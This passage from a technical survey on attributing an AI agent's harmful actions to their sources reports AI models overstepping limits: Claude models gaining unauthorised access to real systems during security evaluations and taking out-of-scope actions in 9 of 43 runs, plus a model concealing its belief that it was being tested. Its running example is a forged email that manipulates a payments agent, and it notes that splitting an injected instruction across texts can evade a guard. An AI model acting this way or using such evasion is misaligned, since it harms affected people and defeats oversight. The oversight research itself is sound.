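Here m is the number of malicious actions available. Without the cleaned text, the log-probability of the user's intended action exceeds that of any malicious action by at least β, and the cleaned text increases this margin by γ. If m is 5 and β + γ is 10, the bound is about 0.5% for 20 steps and 7% for 300. But the proof assumes that γ is positive, which amounts to assuming that the cleaning worked.

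The guard also has to flag the right text. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread an instruction's influence over several texts so that none stands out. They consider this hard because an attack usually needs one decisive instruction. The payments run gives reason to doubt this, because each of the two forged documents had a leave-one-out score close to zero even though either was enough to cause the transfer. Scoring groups of texts together might catch such cases, but Kim and colleagues leave that to future work. They advise operators to combine the guard with other controls, such as limiting the tools an agent can use and asking the user to confirm high-risk actions.

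## Can gradients, attention or internal activations trace the source?

Deletion scores compare how a model responds to different texts, without looking inside it. An overseer with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also examine how it processed the recorded history.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers, called its activation, and update this list in a series of layers. In every layer, several attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the forged email influenced the transfer directly, its content must have passed through these heads.

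### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Here the first quantity is the log-probability of the target action, and the second is e_j, the list of numbers for token j as it enters the model. A common score adds up the gradients for all the tokens in a component:

G(c_i) = Σ over tokens j in c_i of ‖ ∂ log π(a | H) / ∂e_j ‖₁

The bars denote absolute values, so gradients of 0.3 and −0.2 add up to a score of 0.5. This discards the sign, so the score can't distinguish text that encouraged the action from text that discouraged it. A system prompt that forbids payments to new accounts could score as high as the forged email.

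Unlike deletion, gradient scoring leaves the history intact, so no tool call loses its reply. It also needs only one backward pass, a calculation from the model's output back to its input, to score every token in the history.

But a gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss redundant causes. In the earlier example, either forged document is enough to cause the transfer, which has a probability of 0.90 with one document and 0.92 with both. If we could fade the email out gradually, and the probability fell in proportion, the email's gradient with both documents present would be (0.92 − 0.90) / 0.92 = 0.02, the same as its leave-one-out score. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient while fading both documents in together, would give each document half of their joint effect, but it needs many backward passes.

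A backward pass over a long history also takes a lot of memory, because it needs the activations from every layer. For a fairly small model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, one set of activations per layer for 100,000 tokens takes up 26 gigabytes, and an ordinary backward pass keeps several sets. Recomputing some of them instead of storing them saves memory but takes longer. When Qian and colleagues used gradient scoring with a 70-billion-parameter model, it ran out of memory on the longer of their eight runs, so they reported its accuracy only for the runs that finished.

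Gradients can be noisy as well. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a tool that averages gradients over many token positions to read out the concepts a model represents. Noisy gradients from some positions corrupted the average, and the tool worked better once it mostly discarded them.

### Attention weights

For each token t, an attention head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one:

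α(t, j) = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / Σ over m ≤ t of exp(q_t · k_m / √d)

The head computes the lists q_t and k_j, each of length d, from the two tokens' activations. The weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies each token's value, another list of numbers, by its weight and adds the results. The simplest attention score for a component is the total weight that the action's tokens place on it, averaged over all heads.

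This score takes little extra compute, since the model computes the weights anyway, but a large weight doesn't prove that the model used the text. The token's value vector may contribute almost nothing, or later layers may not use what the head copied. An activation in a later layer also contains information from earlier tokens, so a head that places its weight on the agent's reasoning (c7) may be copying details that came from the email.

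An observation's length also affects its share of attention. If a head spread its weight evenly over a history of 100,000 tokens, a 300-token email would get 0.3% of the weight and a 20,000-token log file would get 20%, whatever they contained.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, deal with the differences between heads by learning how far to rely on each one. In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game and answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head places high weights on the three field-goal distances in the answer, while two others favour apparently unrelated words. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), gives each head its own coefficient θ:

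AT2(c_i) = Σ over heads h of θ_h A_h(c_i)

A_h(c_i) is the total weight that head h places on component c_i, averaged over the action's tokens. To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 example texts, made 32 copies of each with a random half deleted, and recorded how the probability of the model's response changed. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted those changes. This takes about 64,000 model runs but only has to be done once. Scoring a new text then takes less than half as long as one ordinary pass through the model.

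AT2, like ContextCite, learns from random deletions of about half the text, so it should ideally give the two forged documents equal credit, whereas leave-one-out gives both almost none. But each deletion leaves the remaining text as recorded, so AT2 predicts only direct effects. When the payments agent fills in the account number, the most useful attention heads may put their weight on c7, the latest place where the number appears.

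Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models, using 400 examples from each of several datasets of news articles, questions and reasoning problems. They deleted the five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the probability of the response fell. They also checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. AT2 consistently did better than gradients and plain average attention, and about as well as a method that makes many deletions in each text and fits a separate formula to the results. Average attention did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini.

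The test most similar to an agent's run traced a reasoning model's answers to the reasoning that preceded them. An agent's history also contains tool calls, error messages and long files, so an overseer would probably have to learn new coefficients from agent runs.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images. It averages the attention over each image region, so large regions don't score higher just because of their size. However, the method learns only from examples that the model answered correctly. If an overseer did the same with agents, the learned coefficients might not suit the harmful runs that most need explaining.

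*AttnTrace* (2025) is closer to the overseer's problem, because it uses attention weights to find malicious text in a long context. Its abstract reports better accuracy and efficiency than earlier tracing methods, and better detection of injected instructions when a detector examines only the text the method traced. But text planted by an attacker is easier to define than the source of an ordinary bad decision. The largest labelled set of agent runs doesn't show how well attention finds such sources, because Chen and colleagues scored those runs only with leave-one-out and the incremental method.

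### Copying activations between runs

Gradients and attention weights describe a run that has already happened. Activation patching intervenes in the model's computation instead. To apply it to the forged email, an overseer would:

1. run the model on the history with the forged email and save its activations
2. run it on the same history with a genuine email of the same length
3. repeat the second run, but overwrite some of its activations with the saved ones, such as those for the account number in layer 10
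4. measure how far this moves the log-probability of the action towards its value in the first run

If L is the log-probability of the action, the share of the difference that the patch restores is

R = (L_patched − L_genuine) / (L_forged − L_genuine)

Suppose the agent is about to write its reasoning in c7, where it accepts the account as correct. The recorded words have a probability of 0.60 after the forged email and 0.05 after the genuine one, and the patch raises the second probability to 0.45. Then R = log(0.45 / 0.05) / log(0.60 / 0.05) = 0.88, so the patched activations carried most of the email's influence at that point.

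A deletion score can show that the email matters, and patching can also show where in the model its influence travels. The overseer can patch one layer, one head or the tokens of one component. If restoring only the activations at c7 reproduces the email's effect on a later step, the influence passed through the agent's reasoning.

Backup pathways can hide such an effect. If two heads each carry the account number, overwriting one head's output with its output from the genuine run changes little, because the other still supplies the number. Later layers can also make up for a disabled head. Copying in the other direction, from the forged run into the genuine one, finds a head that can produce the effect by itself but misses heads that only work together. An overseer therefore has to patch in both directions and try groups of heads, just as deletion tests have to try groups of documents.

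A more basic difficulty with patching long trajectories is that the two histories have to match token by token, or the overseer doesn't know which activation to copy where. When an agent continues freely after a genuine email, it soon writes different text and calls different tools than in the other run. After a few thousand tokens, the two runs may have no corresponding positions.

Keeping the recorded text fixed solves this problem but leaves only the direct effect to explain, and the forged email's direct effect on the transfer was tiny. Patching is much more useful at c7, where the agent first accepts the account. An overseer can find such a point with replays.

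Even then, testing every token separately would take too long. A 32-layer model with a history of 100,000 tokens has 3.2 million combinations of layer and token, and each needs its own run. If the history has 300 components, patching whole components reduces the number of runs to 9,600.

### Finding the failed step in a judge's activations

A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to read a particular fact from a model's activations. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* uses probes to look for the step where a run went wrong. The activations come from outside judge models that read the transcript, not from the agent that made the mistake.

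The researchers ran seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on transcripts from the Who&When benchmark. They took the judge's activation x at the last token of each step and trained a probe to score it:

s(x) = w · x̂ + b

Here x̂ is the rescaled activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe selects the step with the highest score. The table compares the probe with prompting the same models for the answer, using the best of three prompting methods for each, and with prompting five large commercial models. Each range covers all the models in that row.

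| Method | Correct step, runs of about 9 steps | Correct step, runs of about 29 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the small models | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probing the small models | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting in the small models | 22–38% | 11–29% |
| Asking the large models | 43–52% | 25–39% |

The study calls the difference between the first two rows a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The probes found information that the models' answers left out, but unlike the prompted models, they were trained on transcripts with the correct step labelled. A probe could pick up patterns in the labels, such as which agents usually make the mistakes, that the judge never linked to the failure.

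The samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 transcripts, so 29% on the longer runs probably means 8 correct answers out of 28.

Grafting tries to make the judge's written answer match the step its attention heads point to. It uses labelled transcripts to identify heads that often place the most weight on the failed step. On a new transcript, a vote among these heads selects a step, and the method pushes that step's number into the heads that most affect the written answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised accuracy from 14% to 30% on the shorter runs, but only from 7% to 11% on the longer ones.

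These results suggest a low-compute way to choose which steps to replay. They don't show what caused an agent's action, because a judge may identify a mistake or a suspicious email that had no effect on what the agent did. They also give little reason to prefer a small model's activations when an overseer can ask a large model instead.

### Information that an agent holds but doesn't use

Even probing the agent's own activations wouldn't necessarily show which observation led to an action, because the activations can contain information that the agent doesn't use. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied three models in two tasks: finding a route through a small grid with obstacles and buying products from a simulated online shop. In the grid, the agents often went back and forth between the same squares. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did so in 81% of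 runs. Yet a probe of the agents' activations could very accurately reconstruct the part of the map they had seen.

The researchers then trained probes to predict which available action was best. In the grid, the best action was the one that left the shortest route to the goal on the map revealed so far. In the shop, they estimated the value of each product click by letting the agent continue 40 times and averaging the final rewards.

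In the grid, the probe identified the best action while the agent preferred a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model. The agent preferred the best action while the probe missed it in less than 2%. In the shop, the first figure was 40% to 44% and the second was 8% to 13%. The activations contained information that would have improved the agents' choices, but the agents often didn't act on it.

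Decoding an observation from an agent's activations doesn't show that the observation caused the action. For example, a probe might read the date of a meeting from the payments agent's activations as it makes the transfer, even though the calendar output (c5) that contained the date had no effect on the payment. Reading the forged account number from the activations wouldn't by itself show that the number caused the payment either, however suspicious it looks.

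To test whether the decoded information affects the action, Luo and colleagues edited activations in the direction that the probe used, but the effects were weak and inconsistent. An edit based on how activations naturally differ between good and bad actions worked better, especially in later layers. It improved results for all three models in both tasks, and on 100 test grids it raised the smallest model's success rate from 14% to 30%. An overseer who tried only the probe's direction might wrongly conclude that the information could not affect the action.

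The study gives a clear counterexample to the idea that whatever an agent represents must be guiding its actions. It doesn't show how often agents ignore an email or a file in a long run, because its tasks lasted at most 24 steps and its main probes read the value of an action, which is a conclusion drawn from observations, rather than the observations themselves.

### Translating activations into text

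Probes can detect only facts that someone has thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train one language model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction.

This rewards text that contains information about the activation, but it doesn't directly reward true or understandable explanations. In the researchers' tests, the explanations still became more informative during training. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

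Such tools are now central to the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to achieve. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. The team is pursuing this work partly because written reasoning may reveal less in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

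Lindsey also names tracing as a use for interpretability, because investigations of a model often depend on "what contextual factors drove its decisions". That is close to the overseer's question, but a harder test than the ones Fraser-Taliente and colleagues highlight. Their main results concern information in a model's activations, hidden awareness of tests and the diagnosis of deliberately misaligned models, and don't measure how often the tool identifies the observation behind a particular action.

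Four cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) show what such a test would involve. In these cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. If a translated activation mentioned a simulation just before a break-in, it would show that the model was representing that claim. To find out whether the claim led to the break-in, an investigator would have to rerun the model in a sealed copy of the environment with the claim removed.

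The false claim can't explain every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines runs in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Claude Mythos 5 still took actions outside the scope of the evaluation in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Researchers could use a tool that reads activations to look for what differed in those nine runs, then test what they find with replays.

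## What does credit assignment in reinforcement learning measure?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and rewarding good outcomes. The reward often arrives only at the end of a long run, so the training method has to estimate which earlier actions contributed to it. This is the credit assignment problem, which researchers studied long before language-model agents existed. An overseer who traces a harmful action back through hundreds of components faces a similar problem and can use some of the same formulas, but must first adapt them to assign credit to what the agent read instead of what it did.

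### Return, value and advantage

The return is the sum of the rewards from one point in a run to the end. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The value V(H) is the average return when the agent continues from the history H in its usual way. The action value Q(H, a) is the average return when it takes action a first and then continues as usual. The advantage of the action is the difference:

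A(H, a) = Q(H, a) − V(H)

Suppose a payments agent gets a reward of 1 for paying the right account and 0 otherwise. From a certain point, it succeeds in 60% of runs, but in 95% if it calls the vendor first. The call then has an advantage of 0.35.

The reward arrives several steps after the phone call. In training, the agent may pass through a particular point only once, and the single return it gets also depends on everything it does afterwards, so a run can fail despite a sensible phone call or succeed despite carelessness.

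### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning keeps an estimate of V and corrects it after every step, without waiting for the end of the run:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(H_{t+1}) − V(H_t)

V(H_t) ← V(H_t) + α δ_t

Here α is a small number that sets the size of the correction. The phone call brings no immediate reward, so with γ = 1 the first line gives 0 + 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, which is the call's advantage. If the value estimates are exact, δ equals the advantage on average. But the estimates start out wrong, and in the simplest version each update passes information about the final reward back by only one step. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct a wrong estimate grows exponentially with the delay.

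A common remedy is to pass part of each correction further back, with a smaller share for each earlier step. If each step back keeps 95% of the credit, an action 100 steps before the reward gets 0.6%. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) criticizes this method for making time the only measure of relevance. An overseer who used it would be assuming that the latest steps matter most.

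### Moving the reward to where the prediction changed

RUDDER trains a network on finished runs to predict the final return at every step. Each step then receives the change in that prediction as its reward:

R_t = Ĝ(steps 1 to t) − Ĝ(steps 1 to t−1)

These changes add up to the last prediction minus the first. The method then adds a correction for any remaining error, so the total reward and the best policies stay the same. In the Atari game Bowling, where the points arrive only at the end, RUDDER gave the reward to the moves that steered the ball into the pins. It learned faster than a standard method in 32 of 52 Atari games and more slowly in the other 20.

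The incremental score has the same form. Written for the components of an agent's run, the two are:

Incremental score: log π(a | c_1, …, c_i) − log π(a | c_1, …, c_{i−1})

RUDDER: Ĝ(c_1, …, c_i) − Ĝ(c_1, …, c_{i−1})

The incremental score counts only an immediate transfer, whereas RUDDER tracks the run's likely outcome. Just after the forged email (c3), the chance that the money eventually goes to the forger is already 0.90, so RUDDER with an accurate return predictor would credit the email for a transfer five steps later.

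*TRACE* (2026) applies this idea to search agents. It uses a frozen language model to measure how predictable the correct answer is at each tool-call boundary, and credits each turn with the change. If an overseer replaced the correct answer with a harmful action, the result would be very close to the incremental score.

A predictor can also credit a step that contributed nothing. If nothing relevant happens but the prediction drifts from 0.60 to 0.65, the step still gets 0.05 of credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use a network that carries a memory from step to step, because its successive errors tend to cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. They acknowledge that the network struggles with very long sequences and that some false rewards may remain.

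Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe a problem they call explaining away. A predictor given the whole payments run could predict the fraud from the agent's reasoning (c7) and ignore the email, much as leave-one-out does. They therefore give the network only the differences between one step and the next, so that a later step can't replace an earlier one. This is probably harder to do with language-model agents, which keep restating what they have read.

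### Reasoning backwards from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment starts from the way a run ended and asks how likely it is that the agent had taken a particular action. For an outcome Z, the action's credit is

1 − π(a | H) / h(a | H, Z)

where π is the usual probability of the action and h is its probability among the runs that ended in Z. If the action is equally common in both, it gets no credit.

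Suppose that after reading the forged email, the payments agent plans to pay without a phone call in 95% of all runs, and in 99.2% of the runs that end with a payment to the forger. The plan's credit for the fraud is 1 − 0.95/0.992 = 0.04. The phone call appears in 5% of all runs but 0.8% of the fraudulent ones, so its credit is 1 − 0.05/0.008, or about −5.

By Bayes' rule, π/h equals the usual chance of the outcome divided by its chance after the action. In this example, the fraud happens in 90% of all runs from that point and in 94% of the runs with the careless plan, so the credit is (0.94 − 0.90) / 0.94 ≈ 0.04. This is the formula for the probability of necessity, (p − q) / p, except that q is the chance of the outcome under the agent's usual mix of actions rather than its chance without the action.

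The difficult part is estimating h. Harutyunyan and colleagues train a separate model to do it. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid this for tasks that end in success or failure and in which every action has exactly one possible result. They also assume that the chance of success depends only on the current state. They show that

log(h/π) = log P(success after the step) − log P(success before it)

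Like the incremental score, this is a difference between successive log-probabilities. But if every action has only one possible result, no observation could have been different unless the agent had acted differently. An overseer using the shortcut therefore cannot ask what would have happened if a different email had arrived.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) covers teams of agents that act at the same time and share one reward. An older method, difference rewards, takes the team's actual reward and subtracts the reward the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action. Choosing that default action poses the same difficulty as choosing a replacement for a suspect email.

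Their method, COMA, compares the action with the average over everything the agent might have done, while the other agents' actions stay fixed:

A_i = Q(s, u) − Σ over u′ of π_i(u′) Q(s, u with u′ as agent i's action)

Here, s is the state, u is the list of all the agents' actions, and π_i is agent i's policy. A trained network called a critic estimates Q, so the method needs no reruns. In battles from the strategy game StarCraft, COMA's win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than that of the same system with an ordinary value baseline.

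In a hypothetical payment system, a clerk agent enters an account number, and a checker agent decides whether to release the day's payments without seeing the number. Fraud requires both a forged number and the release. If the clerk enters the forged number 10% of the time and the checker releases payments 80% of the time, the clerk's credit for a fraud is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the checker's is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. Both actions were essential, but the checker gets less credit because it was doing what it usually does. The two credits add up to 1.10, so they aren't shares of the blame.

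### Methods for language-model agents

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Of the 56 that propose a core method, 31 deal at least partly with agents, 21 with reasoning and four with teams. Of the 42 core papers examined in full, 32 address the lack of reliable checks on intermediate steps, but only 19 address the difficulty of repeating a run exactly and ten address relevant information missing from the log.

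The simplest widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives every step of a run the same credit. The agent attempts a task several times, and run i with return R_i receives

A_i = (R_i − mean return) / standard deviation of the returns

GRPO gives every step of a run the same credit. If two of eight attempts succeed, each step of a successful run gets 1.73 and each step of a failed run gets −0.58. Zhang's survey points out that one wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it. An overseer can't use these values to identify which step mattered.

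*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison between actions taken from the same situation. Its method, GiGPO, finds states that recur across the attempts, such as the same page of search results in an online shop. It then groups the actions taken there and compares their discounted returns. In the paper's example, one run clicks the second item, goes back, clicks the first item and succeeds, while another goes to the next page and fails.

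If the run ends on the correct click and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the returns are 1 for the first item, 0.81 for the second and 0 for the next page. Subtracting their mean gives 0.40, 0.21 and −0.60. The ranking is sensible, but the mistaken click on the second item gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it. GiGPO also depends on repeated states, so when no state recurs, as in most long runs with changing emails and files, only the GRPO score remains.

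*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself to estimate the hindsight probabilities. Its method, HCAPO, puts the successful outcome in the prompt and computes the probability of each recorded action, averaged per token. It then divides this by the mean for the whole run and limits extreme values. The result is multiplied by the run's discounted return, standardised and added to the GRPO score. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated shop.

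The division is a weak point for using the scores in attribution. The original formula divides an action's hindsight probability by its own usual probability, but Tan and colleagues divide by an average over the run's actions. Suppose a routine action has a probability of 0.9 with or without knowledge of the outcome, while a decisive one rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the run's mean is 0.6. The original formula gives the routine action a ratio of 1 and the decisive action 1.67, correctly ranking the decisive action first. HCAPO's ratios are 1.5 and 0.83, which puts the routine action first.

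Turn-level Adjudicated Reinforcement Learning (TARL) uses a language model to judge each turn. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) uses an adapted version in which the judge scores each turn −1, 0 or 1. This needs no repeated states or reruns, but the score is the judge's opinion of the turn, not a measurement of its effect.

The closest method to the overseer's experiment is C3, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, built for teams of language-model agents. For each message, it restores the record up to that point, samples several alternative messages from the same agent, and lets the team finish the task after each one. The credit of message j is

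Â_j = mean return after message j − mean return after the other messages

The second mean gives more weight to messages with more continuations. C3's estimate is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects what follows, or if the rerun redraws any random part from the right probabilities. With four continuations per message in a team of two, its rankings correlated at 0.69 with rankings from 16 separate continuations, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same runs. Rankings from two sets of 16 continuations correlated at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the limit of what this test could show.

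Few works yet assign this kind of credit to single messages. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found only one among 84 works, C3.

### Why training gives no credit to observations

Most of these methods use their credit scores in a policy gradient, which changes the model's weights in the direction

E[ Σ over t of A_t ∇ log π(a_t | H_t) ]

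This makes actions with positive credit more likely and actions with negative credit less likely. An incoming email has no term in the sum, because the agent's policy didn't produce it. Knowing that the email caused the fraud wouldn't determine which weights to change during training.

The temporal-difference formula shows what happens to the email's influence. One step of it covers both the agent's action and the observation that comes back. With γ = 1 and no immediate reward, it splits into two parts:

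V(H_{t+1}) − V(H_t) = [Q(H_t, a_t) − V(H_t)] + [V(H_{t+1}) − Q(H_t, a_t)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the action. The second is the change the observation caused, and it averages to zero over all the observations that might have followed. In training, the second bracket is noise that makes the action harder to judge, so researchers try to remove it. An overseer looking for the source of a fraud wants the second bracket and would often discard the first.

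### Making the harmful action the return

The reward in training usually measures task success, which may have little to do with the harm. So the first change is to set the return to 1 if the money goes to the forged account and 0 if it doesn't. The value of a history is then the chance that the fraud will follow, and a positive advantage means the action made the fraud more likely.

An overseer can estimate these chances with placebo replays that start after each component. The figures for the forged email and the agent's reasoning come from the earlier example, and those for c4 to c6 are newly invented.

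| Component | Chance of fraud before | Chance of fraud after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| c4, the plan | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| c5, the calendar | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| c6, the vendor file | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| c7, the reasoning | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| c8, the transfer | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The agent's own actions receive a total credit of only 0.10. Once the forged email had arrived, the agent behaved much as it usually would, so a method that scores only actions would miss most of the explanation, which has to lie in earlier events. The forged vendor file also gets zero credit, but only because it was already on the disk in every replay, so opening it didn't change the odds.

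### Treating an observation as the environment's choice

To give the email a credit, we can treat its arrival as a move by the environment. An agent's action has natural alternatives, which are the other actions that its policy might have produced. The email needs a list of alternatives too, with a probability for each. If q(e) is the probability of email e, then

Credit of c3 = V(c_1, c_2, c_3) − Σ over e of q(e) V(c_1, c_2, e)

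In a team of agents, part of this list already exists. One agent's message is another agent's observation, so the sender's policy supplies the alternatives, and C3 samples from it. Nobody has such a policy for the outside world, so the overseer has to choose q. With the earlier chances of fraud (0.90 after the forged email, 0.30 after a genuine one and 0.85 after none), the credit is:

| Emails that could have arrived | Average chance of fraud | Credit of the forged email |
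|---|---|---|
| Genuine only | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 99% genuine, 1% forged | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 69% genuine, 30% none, 1% forged | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Half genuine, half forged | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows are the two total effects from the earlier example, and the others are weighted averages of effects. In the fourth row, if forged emails become common, each one gets less credit for the fraud it causes, although the agent is just as easily fooled. An overseer who wants to know how much harm a forgery does should leave forgeries out of q.

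The same treatment gives the vendor file some credit. Suppose a genuine file would have lowered the chance of fraud to 0.20, and half of the possible files are genuine. The average chance is then 0.57, and the forged file's credit is 0.94 − 0.57 = 0.37. The email's credit would also change, because the chance of fraud after the email would now be an average over both kinds of file.

Zhang's survey gives a general definition of credit that fits this approach. Credit is defined as the difference in return between the recorded unit and a replacement drawn from a declared distribution, with the earlier state and the rules for continuing the run held the same. The definition is meant for the agent's own tokens, tool calls, memory operations and messages, but it also works for an incoming email.

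A learned return predictor can't replace this experiment, because it learns which events occur together. Suppose that forgers who send a false email always alter the vendor file too, that such forgeries are rare, and that the fraud almost never happens without them. The predicted chance of fraud then jumps from about 0 to 0.90 when the forged email arrives, so RUDDER's formula would give the email 0.90. But replacing only the email lowers the chance from 0.90 to 0.30. The remaining 0.30 is due to the altered file, and the formula would credit it to the email because the email predicts that the file was altered.

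Recorded runs can even leave it unclear whether a step helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an example, restated here for an agent with two tools. An unlogged factor determines which tool the agent picks. The agent picks each tool half the time and always succeeds. The first tool might work on every task and the second only on the tasks where the agent chose it, or the reverse might be true. The first tool is better in one case and worse in the other, but both cases produce exactly the same log, so collecting more logs can't show which tool is better.

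### Good training signals can rank steps wrongly

Even among the agent's own actions, a score that improves training need not put the steps in the right order. The reason is that training methods may subtract a baseline b(H) from the credit, and any baseline that depends only on the history leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Foerster and colleagues give the proof for COMA, and for a single agent it takes one line:

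Σ over a of π(a | H) ∇ log π(a | H) b(H) = b(H) ∇ Σ over a of π(a | H) = b(H) ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all the possible actions always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. But the baseline can be different at each step, and subtracting different amounts can change which step has the highest score. For the payments run, three kinds of credit all give the same expected gradient:

| Step | Return of the whole run | Action value, Q | Advantage, Q − V |
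|---|---|---|---|
| c4, the plan | 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| c7, the reasoning | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| c8, the transfer | 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The first column doesn't distinguish the steps, while the transfer ranks first in the second column and the plan ranks first in the third. All three give the same expected direction of training, but they differ in how noisy the training is, which is why the choice of baseline matters in practice. An overseer has a reason to prefer the advantage, because the action value is high for any late step in a run that has already gone wrong.

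Chen and colleagues describe a related problem with removing an agent's message instead of replacing it. Removal adds the same amount to the credit of every alternative message at one point in the run, so the best alternative stays the best. But the amount differs from point to point, so comparisons between steps or between agents can be wrong, and more reruns don't fix this.

Standardising the scores, by subtracting the mean at each state and dividing by the spread, has a similar effect. Feng and colleagues make this optional in GiGPO, and Zhu and colleagues always do it. Suppose two actions at one state lead to success 50% and 51% of the time, and two actions at another state 10% and 90%. After standardisation, each pair scores −1 and +1. The agent still learns which action is better at each state, but the scores no longer show that the choice at the second state mattered 80 times as much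 as the choice at the first.

Haiyue Zhang compared several credit scores with executed reruns and concludes that the scores don't have to order the steps correctly for learning to be useful. HCAPO's gain of 13.8 percentage points on ALFWorld is good evidence that its scores help train an agent, but an overseer would need to test them separately before using them to find the step that mattered.

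## Do credit scores agree with executed reruns?

The direct way to check a credit score is to rerun the agent from each step and compare the score with what happens. Haiyue Zhang did this for 43 runs from ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the agent. At four turns in each run, Zhang restored the state, had the agent take either its original action or one of four alternatives, and let it continue 16 times after each. The effect of a turn was

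Effect = success rate after the original action − average success rate after the four alternatives

Zhang then repeated all the reruns with new random seeds. The two sets together contain 43 × 4 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations.

### How well the reruns agree with each other

The second set shows how much of a measured effect is due to chance, which limits how closely any score can match that effect. The table compares the full second set with parts of the first.

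| Continuations per action in the first set | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Average difference in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

A few large effects can produce a high linear correlation, but a rank correlation gives all 172 turns equal weight. More reruns greatly improved agreement on the sizes of the effects but hardly improved agreement on the order of the turns. The final rank correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.52.

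Only three of the 172 effects in the second set were distinguishable from zero. Zhang's test is conservative because it computes an interval for each of the five actions and then combines their worst cases. Even if none of the 80 continuations at a turn succeeds, the effect's interval runs from −0.28 to 0.28. If the alternatives never succeed, the original action has to succeed in at least 10 of its 16 continuations for the effect to be distinguishable from zero. Pooling the 64 continuations from the four alternatives would probably detect a few more effects.

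But it wouldn't change much, because most turns seem to have made little difference. The median interval is 0.589 wide, the width that results when 79 of the 80 continuations end the same way. At such a turn, the task's outcome was probably already decided, and the turn's rank depends on one chance result. Zhang also compared pairs of turns from the same run. In 108 of 258 pairs, at least one set of reruns gave both turns the same effect. The two sets agreed on the order of 103 of the other 150 pairs (69%, versus 50% by chance).

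Sixteen reruns per action are enough to find an effect as large as the forged email's 0.60, but too few to rank small effects. If a credit score and the reruns disagree about which of two minor steps had the larger effect, the reruns may be wrong.

Far more reruns don't always solve this. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, simulated teams of eight firefighting agents that each choose among 20 actions. Even 256 reruns of each action were too few to rank them, although the reruns shared the same random events, such as where the fire spread. Sharing random events normally helps because the variance of a difference is

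Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

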